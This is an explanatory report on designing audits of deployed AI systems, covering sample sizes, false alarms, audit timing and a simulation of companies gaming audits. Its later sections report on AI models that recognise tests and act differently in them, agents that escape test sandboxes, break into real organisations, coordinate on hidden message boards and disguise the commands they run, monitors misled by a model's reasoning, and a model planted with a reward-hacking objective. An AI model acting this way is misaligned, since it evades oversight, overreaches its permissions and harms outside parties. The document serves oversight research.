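An audit is more likely to find a problem if it includes more tests. If each independent trial has probability r of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on r, at 95% confidence, of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By Srivastava's calculation, it therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Even at that rate, a system with 50,000 conversations a month could have 50 failures a month.

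The trials have to be independent, and they have to resemble real use. If the auditors run 30 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt always gives the same result, they have run only 30 independent trials, and the limit is about 10%. Similarly, testing a system with 3,000 polite refund requests reveals little about how it responds to attackers.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result, meaning one with no harmful responses, should change an auditor's mind. If a system's rate of harmful responses could be either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds of the higher rate, and 458 prompts cut them to a tenth. If the rate could be either 0.1% or 0.05%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. When the higher rate is about 1 in 70,000 and the alternative is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts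 only halve the odds.

Skilled attacks can provide much more evidence per attempt than standard test prompts. Kaur gives the invented example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed attempt is as reassuring as about 4,400 standard test prompts that produce no harm, for a harm with a 0.1% rate. But an attack that succeeds equally often against both systems provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high. So for rare and serious harms, auditors should improve their attacks before they add more prompts.

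#### One attempt or many

A clean record on single attempts can also be falsely reassuring when an agent may try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an agent has to complete in stages. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each one. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

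The record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Each try at a stage counts as one attempt. The limit is lower for an agent that keeps its progress because it needs just one success at each stage, in any number of tries, while the other agent needs four successes in a row. Both figures hold only if the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish. Auditors should therefore find out what an agent saves between attempts before deciding how many tests are enough.

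#### Detecting a change since the last audit

It takes more trials to detect a change than many people expect. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The number of trials needed at each audit is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

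If auditors tested only 600 fresh cases at each audit, they would miss a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% about 70% of the time. To detect a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, they would need about 7,700 cases at each audit.

Auditors need fewer cases if they repeat the same ones and compare the results one by one, as with the shop's core test set. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how reliably AI agents operate computer networks, uses the same method. In the best case, where every test that failed last time fails again, auditors would need only about 800 cases to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

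#### Spreading the tests over the year

When the aim is only to find a problem, dividing the same number of checks among more audits can help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if 10% of cases are faulty, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If a company makes all 44 checks in one yearly audit, the mean wait is about 186 days by the formula for imperfect audits. If it makes 11 checks each quarter instead, each audit has only a 69% chance of finding a faulty case, but the mean wait falls to about 87 days.

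This works well for a review of refund records, which needs little preparation, but badly for an audit that needs a new test environment or many interviews each time.

### False alarms

An audit that measures many things will find some apparent changes by chance. If auditors compare 50 measures with the previous audit's results, testing each at the 5% level, they will get an average of 2.5 false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

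The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. The auditors then test each of the 50 measures at the 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) uses a correction of this kind to make its confidence limits hold for every hypothesis at once. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. With 50 measures, the auditors would need about 5,000 trials per audit, instead of 2,300, to keep their 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2%.

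The auditors could instead keep the 5% level and retest whatever looks worse on fresh cases. On average, only about 0.125 false alarms would survive the second test. They would need to repeat only a few measures, but a real change with an 80% chance of showing up in each test would have only a 64% chance of showing up in both. For a serious risk, they should investigate after the first alarm.

Checking the same data repeatedly causes a similar problem. If the auditors check their results five times as the trials come in and stop as soon as a difference reaches the 5% significance level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. To keep it at 5%, they can use a stricter level of about 1.6% at each check, or test only once, after all the trials are complete.

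The shop could divide a yearly false-alarm allowance of 5% among four quarterly comparisons, at 1.25% each. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also divides its error rate, for AI agents that keep reusing one benchmark to judge changes to themselves. If the shop made a single allowance last forever, for example by halving the level at every audit, the eighth comparison would have to meet a level of about 0.02%, and the audit would detect only a very large change. Renewing the allowance each year means accepting a false alarm in about one year out of twenty.

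These corrections are for rates that vary by chance. If the payment system is supposed to block every unapproved refund above $100 and one gets through, the auditors have found a fault, however many other things they measured.

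## How a known schedule can be gamed

An organisation that knows the audit dates can tidy up shortly before the auditors arrive, or choose which figures to report and when. Surprise visits make tidying up harder, but they do not prevent the AI model itself from detecting a test and behaving differently in it. That can happen on any date, without anyone at the organisation intending it.

Suppose the shop's managers know that the auditors will test the approval team in September. In late August they bring in two extra approvers and tell everyone to read each case properly. The team catches most of the planted requests, and by October the extra approvers have gone. Nobody has lied to the auditors, but the result is misleading because the improvement was temporary. Preparation misleads only in that case, and some of it is useful. For example, a manager might find the abandoned alert mailbox in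 August and fix it for good before the auditors arrive.

A manager could report selectively without changing how the shop works. If the auditors ask what share of refunds broke the policy, the manager could leave out weekends, when temporary staff work, or count only refunds above $50. Each choice might be defensible on its own.

### A simulation of misreporting

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports one figure, such as a compliance rate, in each of 12 rounds. The rounds stand for six years, because very large platforms publish reports every six months under the EU's Digital Services Act. The true figure changes slightly at random from round to round. The auditor commits to a plan first, and the company then commits to a way of reporting, usually knowing the audit dates.

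In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and compares it with the reported one. The auditor flags the report if the gap is larger than:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases it is based on. This is the usual 95% margin for sampling error, which is 3.1 percentage points for a figure of 50% based on 1,000 cases.

Burnat and Davidson tried five ways of reporting against five audit policies:

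- one audit, in the sixth round
- an audit every third round
- four audits in randomly chosen rounds, with the dates published
- an audit every third round that also rejects any report based on fewer than 500 cases
- audits in the fifth and ninth rounds, switching to every round once a gap exceeds 4 points

They ran each combination 30 times with different random numbers. The table gives the average number of rounds before an audit flagged the company, counting a run without detection as 12 rounds.

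| What the company does | One audit | Every third round | Random rounds | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points in every round | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reports the highest of five noisy estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Adds 5 points and cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
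| Adds 5 points only in rounds without an audit | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The first audit catches a constant 5-point misreport, because the misreport exceeds the 3.1-point margin. Detection time therefore depends only on when that audit happens. Periodic audits take 2.0 rounds because the first one comes in the third round. The random schedule takes 1.3 because its first audit happened to come earlier, though it would average 1.6 in the long run. The difference is not a reason to choose random dates, because an auditor who started in the first round would catch the company immediately.

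In the last row of the table, a company that reports honestly whenever it expects an audit, and adds 5 points otherwise, escapes detection under every policy. Random dates don't help if the auditor publishes them. Escalation doesn't help either, because the auditor never sees a gap that would trigger it.

Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private. A company that misreported in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed four dates and reported honestly only in those rounds was caught after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. The guesser could have escaped only by picking all four dates correctly, a chance of 1 in 495.

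Cutting the sample from 1,000 cases to 100 widens the margin of error from 3.1 points to 9.8, which is enough to hide the 5-point misreport. More frequent audits don't solve this. Under the escalation policy, the auditor saw the gap in the fifth round and audited every round after that, but still had no statistical grounds to reject any of the reports. Requiring at least 500 cases exposes the company at the first audit.

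But the auditor then rejects the report just for having a small sample, so a shop with only 300 refunds in a reporting period would fail every time, even if its figures were honest. Burnat and Davidson suggest that future rules look at how the sample size changes over time. A shop would then need to explain a sudden drop from 1,000 cases to 100, but probably not a steady 300.

These results come from a simulation in which the company gains nothing by misreporting and loses nothing when caught, so they can't show which strategy a real company would choose. The simulation uses no data on real firms. Burnat and Davidson chose values such as the 5-point misreport and the tenfold cut to trigger its mechanisms. The simulated auditor also knows the true figure exactly, which real auditors never do. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research that found inconsistencies in what platforms report under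 the Digital Services Act, but that research could not tell whether the platforms had misreported on purpose. The simulation is useful for finding weaknesses in an audit plan, but it doesn't show how often companies exploit them.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

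Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models 746 transcripts, some of each, and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the group Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

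A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied. It also describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

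#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models had rates of compliance with requests that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites a study in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour.

Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line added to the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it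 very tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5. cheema reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the models look better or worse, or by how much.

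*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct objective raised its score substantially, while giving it an incorrect objective lowered the score. These findings can be reconciled with peralice's result, because the extra line in that experiment also told the model what the benchmark measured.

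A more alarming case occurred in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that when the researchers reran the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise against excusing such behaviour as an artefact of the test, because the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

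The studies also differ in whether they measure what a model can recognise, what it writes about a test or how it then acts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes from eight experiments on 37 open models that a safety claim based on benchmarks should specify which of these was measured.

### Comparing one audit with the next

A core test set shows a trend only if the model treats the tests in the same way each time. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly pays out in 20% of difficult cases when it takes them for real, but in 5% when it recognises a test. In March it recognises 30% of the test cases, so its measured error rate is:

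0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5% = 15.5%

By September the supplier has replaced the model. The new one recognises 80% of the audit cases, so the measured error rate falls to 8%. The agent seems to have halved its errors, although it treats real customers the same as before. Even if its error rate with real customers had risen to 30%, the September audit would have shown only 10%.

If the recognition rate had stayed at 30%, the same deterioration would have raised the measured rate from 15.5% to 22.5%, and the auditors would have noticed. When the bias is steady, the measured rate is wrong, but auditors can still see whether it is rising or falling. The evidence from Li and colleagues suggests that the bias won't stay steady, because newer models recognise more tests. Running the old and new models side by side doesn't remove the problem, since each model recognises tests at its own rate.

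According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested in the circumstances of the July incident, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. If two well-resourced teams with good access can't settle that, the shop's auditors shouldn't expect to settle it from a pass rate.

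Auditors can at least measure how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, and report this beside each audit's result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, which suggests that most of the other tests were reasonably realistic. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Auditors could also run a sample of cases twice, with and without a line explaining what the test measures. If that line makes a bigger difference in September than it did in March, they should distrust any trend in the results between those audits.

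Some comparisons between audits hold up even if the model recognizes the test. If the auditors send a $101 refund request to the payment system themselves, the agent's beliefs don't affect whether the system blocks it. A serious failure also counts however the model interpreted the situation, but apparent improvements in the model's own conduct need extra evidence.

### What tests built from real usage can repair

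Auditors can make a test less recognisable by building it from real conversations. They take a past exchange with a customer, delete the agent's last reply and have the current agent write a new one. The customer's spelling, impatience and irrelevant details are genuine, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The mix of requests is also closer to what the shop receives.

This doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by some models look more like real use than those written by others, whichever model judges them. Even after they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model's identity accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. If the shop changed models in June, its old conversations would still carry the previous model's style, and the new agent might recognise them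 more or less often for that reason alone. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being examined.

The customer also can't answer the new agent's reply. If the old agent refused a refund and the new one asks for a photo of the broken lamp, the customer's next message in the log no longer makes sense. The method therefore works best for single decisions, and persistent customers like the one in Amla's story are hard to reproduce with it. Past traffic also includes only attacks that someone has already tried on the shop, and an agent with tools may detect that it is connected to a test account.

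The refunds the agent has already paid don't have these problems, because it made those decisions in real use. Hsu and Arnesen have begun to track the gap between test results and such decisions directly, and the shop could do the same on a small scale. If the agent accepts weak evidence in 5% of test cases but in 15% of comparable real ones, the auditors should trust the real-use figure and find out what makes the test easy to spot. They still need people to judge the real cases, as well as artificial tests for events too rare or too harmful to wait for.

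### Unannounced visits

The main argument for unannounced audits is that an organisation can't tidy up for a visit it doesn't expect. The simulation with private dates supports this, though a simulation is only limited evidence. Charnock and colleagues list four options for timing the visits in an embedded assessment: periodically, after events, when the developer chooses, or at the evaluator's discretion.

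#### What happened in American hospitals

Hospitals offer some evidence of how people behave when inspectors arrive without warning. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, inspects them for about a week every 18 to 36 months without announcing the date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks from 2008 to 2012 with those admitted in the three weeks before or the three weeks after. The inspection weeks had 244,787 admissions and the other weeks had about 1.46 million, and the two groups of patients had similar characteristics.

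Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused the difference, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among those patients, with an interval from about 25 to 540. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. When the researchers reassigned the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting drops.

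The effect is small, and its cause is unclear. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in length of stay or in the other outcomes they measured, such as infections. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article on the study, that the researchers thought greater vigilance by clinicians might explain the result. The study has no group of hospitals with announced inspections, so it can't show that unannounced inspections work better than announced ones.

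The study found that hospital mortality rose again after the inspectors left. If staff vigilance explains the drop, inspectors see an unusually good week even when they arrive unannounced. The Joint Commission responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, that hospitals should find out what they do differently in those weeks and do it all year.

The same thing would probably happen at the shop. Approvers who hear at nine o'clock that auditors are in the building will be reading every case by ten. The auditors would learn more from last week's refunds and that morning's agent settings than from watching the team work.

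#### What surprise costs

Surprise visits are disruptive. In Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena, who co-wrote the study, calls an inspection "an enormous fire drill" and says the distraction could easily have harmed patients, although the study found the opposite. Hospitals also still prepare for surprise visits, and AcademyHealth notes that they now often train their staff in "survey readiness". That training is worthwhile if it improves care all year rather than just teaching staff how to talk to inspectors.

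A full audit of an AI system is also hard to conduct without notice, because someone has to arrange the auditors' access and the engineers' time in advance and, at a frontier developer, prepare precautions against exposing trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which avoids the problem because evaluators who already have access don't need to announce what they will examine next.

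Random timing also lets ordinary problems last longer. With audits exactly 91 days apart, the average wait from the start of a problem to the next audit is about 46 days. If the auditors choose one random day in each quarter, the average wait is about 53 days. If audits come completely at random, four times a year on average, it is 91 days. The wait is longer because random dates leave some long gaps, and a problem is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one.

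Completely random audits leave no period when a manager can safely loosen the rules. A manager who loosens them for 30 days between known quarterly dates runs no risk of a visit, but if the audits were completely random and just as frequent on average, the chance of a visit in those 30 days would be about 28%. Auditing on one random day per quarter is a compromise, but once the auditors have visited, the manager knows they won't return before the next quarter begins.

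The shop can keep its full audits in March and September and add short unannounced checks that need no preparation, such as comparing the live settings with the approved version or setting off an alert.

It can also announce the date of the audit but not which days the auditors will examine. In September, the auditors pick 20 random days since March and read the refunds from those days. If the managers cleaned up only in the last two weeks, 18 or 19 of the 20 days would probably fall before the clean-up. This gives the auditors most of the benefit of private dates without a surprise visit, provided the shop can't alter its logs. The logs don't record whether approvers read the cases. To test that, someone outside the team can plant a few false requests on random days throughout the year.

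## Evidence from AI systems on what scheduled reassessment catches

A scheduled audit is worth holding only if it finds faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A case shows this only if it meets three conditions: the fault existed between audits, neither monitoring nor an event had led anyone to it, and a scheduled check found it first. If the shop's auditors discover at their scheduled September audit that the payment block has been off since April, the case meets all three. If a customer reports the fault in August, the case doesn't count, even though the auditors would have found the fault a month later.

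No public case from a frontier developer clearly meets all three conditions. No study seems to have compared scheduled audits with event-triggered reviews on the same AI systems, either. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for auditing after deployment but don't test how often audits should happen, and Srivastava offers seven hypotheses for others to test.

A proper comparison of systems with and without scheduled audits would need many faults. Suppose monitoring and event-triggered reviews find 75% of faults within three months, and adding quarterly audits raises this to 90%. Researchers would need about 97 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many serious faults to study, so researchers would probably have to plant them. Until someone does, the evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and the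 key fact in each is who noticed the fault first.

### Measurements repeated on a schedule

The best-known recurring audit of chatbots comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In July 2024 it began testing ten leading chatbots every month. Its analysts chose ten false claims and put each one to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for help spreading it. This produced 300 answers across the ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later.

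Regular testing appears to have caught that decline, but part of it arose because the chatbots answered more questions. They declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. As a share of the questions they did answer, false claims rose from 26% to 35%, about half of the apparent increase. The claims tested also changed between rounds, so the later ones may have been harder. The developers may already have known about the problem, in which case NewsGuard was only the first to publish it.

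A single chatbot's score is much less reliable than the total. With only 30 answers in a given month, a chatbot with a true rate of 35% could easily score between 18% and 52%.

The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly tested the safeguards of successive models. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (a technique that works across many harmful requests) in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. This is good evidence that the second model had stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show whether either model's safeguards weakened after release, which a scheduled audit of a deployed system would look for.

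Facchini's repeat test comes closer to showing what scheduled reassessment catches, because it found an undocumented change in one model's pattern of bias. But the test was a repeated research experiment rather than an audit of a deployed system, and a change in a model's pattern of bias isn't necessarily harmful.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from medicine. Hospitals use statistical models to predict outcomes such as death or kidney damage, and the predictions become less accurate as patients and treatments change. In 2019, Davis and colleagues at Vanderbilt University compared three policies: never updating a model, refitting it every year, and updating it when a statistical test showed a need. The test-based policy generally produced better-calibrated predictions than the other two.

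That result favours repairing a model in response to a trigger rather than on a fixed schedule, but it isn't about when to look for faults. The trigger also depends on hospitals learning what happened to their patients. The shop has no equivalent signal to test, because it doesn't learn which refunds were undeserved unless someone investigates.

### Faults that users noticed first

Complaints revealed several well-documented faults at AI companies. OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user trials looked good before it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A quarterly audit would have had about a 3% chance of taking place in the three days before the company began to withdraw the update.

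On 5 August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes caused a model to miss the most likely next word.

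Users complained, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline they described, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began. A quarterly audit would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in that month, and even then, auditors relying on the same evaluations would probably have missed the fault.

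Users also complained about the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 before the company's tests could reproduce them. In all three cases, better tests would have helped more than extra audits. These faults annoyed users, but customers who receive refunds they don't deserve have no reason to complain, so we can infer little from these cases about how soon the shop would hear of overpayments.

### Break-ins found by searching old records

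The best evidence for regularly searching old records comes from an unscheduled search. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by checking its own records. Starting on 23 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

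The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.

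The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed any of them. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and they hadn't noticed either.

The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic later said it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had overlooked a set that also involved internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

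The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for at least six months. If Anthropic had searched its test records every quarter, it would have had about two chances to find the incident before August, though the first search's failure shows that either could have missed it. The event that eventually triggered the review was another company's announcement, which few lists of triggers would include. If OpenAI's models hadn't attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic might have gone much longer without looking.

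Monitoring might have been better still, because it could have interrupted a break-in within hours, while an audit would have taken weeks or months. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents to see which of its monitors would have caught them. Its new monitors for escapes from test environments reliably caught them. The classifiers that protect its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the automatic permission check in Claude Code would have stopped two. But Anthropic had only recently built the new monitors, and it didn't use those classifiers or the permission check in cybersecurity tests because legitimate test activity sets them off too often.

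Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the incident with the malicious package. It flagged about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to believe that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the messages and actions, it flagged about half. An auditor who uses AI to search old transcripts could be misled in the same way, and should have the AI read the transcripts both with and without the model's reasoning.

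Anthropic found the break-ins with a quick search, but understanding them took longer. On 30 July, a week after the search began, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after further study, it attributed them partly to recklessness and biased reasoning in the models, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

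All four occurred in internal tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. They show how long a serious fault can go unnoticed at a well-resourced company, but not how often this happens in systems that customers use.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's case was different because people inside the company saw part of the problem early. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents during a training run on 12 May. It left the note in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI used to supply software packages to its test environments. On 26 May an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but it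 didn't stop the evaluation.

By 4 July the agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it went down. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board the agents had made there. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI received the security alert that led it to its own agents.

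The internet access was therefore detected within a few days, but about seven more weeks passed before OpenAI understood what was happening. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

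This is a fairly clear example of an event-triggered review that was too narrow. After the outage, the security team repaired the service but did not establish why so many supposedly isolated agents had been using it. A scheduled audit with a wider scope might have connected the late-May sighting with the June alert.

An audit would also have needed good timing. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before the main attack, so a quarterly audit would have had about an even chance of falling between the two. If the auditors took three weeks to report, the chance of a report arriving in time would drop to about 27%. The auditors would also have had to cover internal research systems and talk to the team that had seen the activity.

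Some of the conditions behind the attack were visible in OpenAI's records. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. A regular review could have found both the unsolved tasks and this increase. It is less clear whether reviewers would have recognised the unsolved tasks as a security risk and not just a defect in the test.

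### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have now worked inside both companies, but their visits don't test a periodic schedule. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 on a deep audit and found monitoring weaknesses that nothing else had revealed. This is encouraging for scheduled audits, but Charnock and colleagues describe the visit as an initial pilot. Nobody can tell how long the weaknesses had existed, because there was no earlier visit to compare it with.

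The work at OpenAI was an event-triggered review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

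OpenAI limited the visitors' investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The visitors therefore couldn't examine why the early warnings had failed, which matters most for deciding whether regular audits would have helped. They also couldn't question the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

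On the first two visits, the evaluators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. As at Anthropic, the first search of the records had missed relevant cases. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the evaluators relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time.

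The records weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had in places made it look as though it had run a different command. METR found only small tests of this technique, all easy to spot, but couldn't rule out that an agent had successfully altered or deleted logs. An auditor who arrives months later depends even more on these logs, so companies need to keep copies where their agents can't change them.

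Newer arrangements with independent evaluators may provide better evidence about repeated assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. If these evaluators stay for several years and record when each fault began, who found it and how, their records could show what regular reassessment adds.

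METR has also reviewed the section on automated research in two successive Anthropic Risk Reports, publishing its review of the February 2026 report in May and its review of the August report in November. This is one of the few outside checks to have been repeated at a frontier developer. METR's Frontier Risk Report has had only one round. The disagreement over Anthropic's early-warning threshold came from the second review, which METR published 16 weeks after the date it assessed. They disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, much of which METR said could plausibly be read in several ways, so the disagreement doesn't amount to the discovery of a hidden fault.

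### How often deep audits find planted faults

Researchers can measure how sensitive an audit is by planting a fault and seeing whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. In an exercise published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score models during training, then gave it to four teams. Three teams could study the model's inner workings and its training data, and they discovered the objective within three days. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would and did not find the objective.

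Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the difference in access plausibly explains the different results. The shop's auditors are in the same position as the fourth team with the supplier's model, so they have a poor chance of finding something hidden in it.

Automated auditors did less well in a similar exercise that Anthropic published in July 2025. A single AI agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. By the formula for imperfect audits, quarterly audits with a 13% success rate would take about 22 months on average to find the problem, compared with under six months at 42%. These figures hold only if each audit's chance of success is unaffected by earlier failures.

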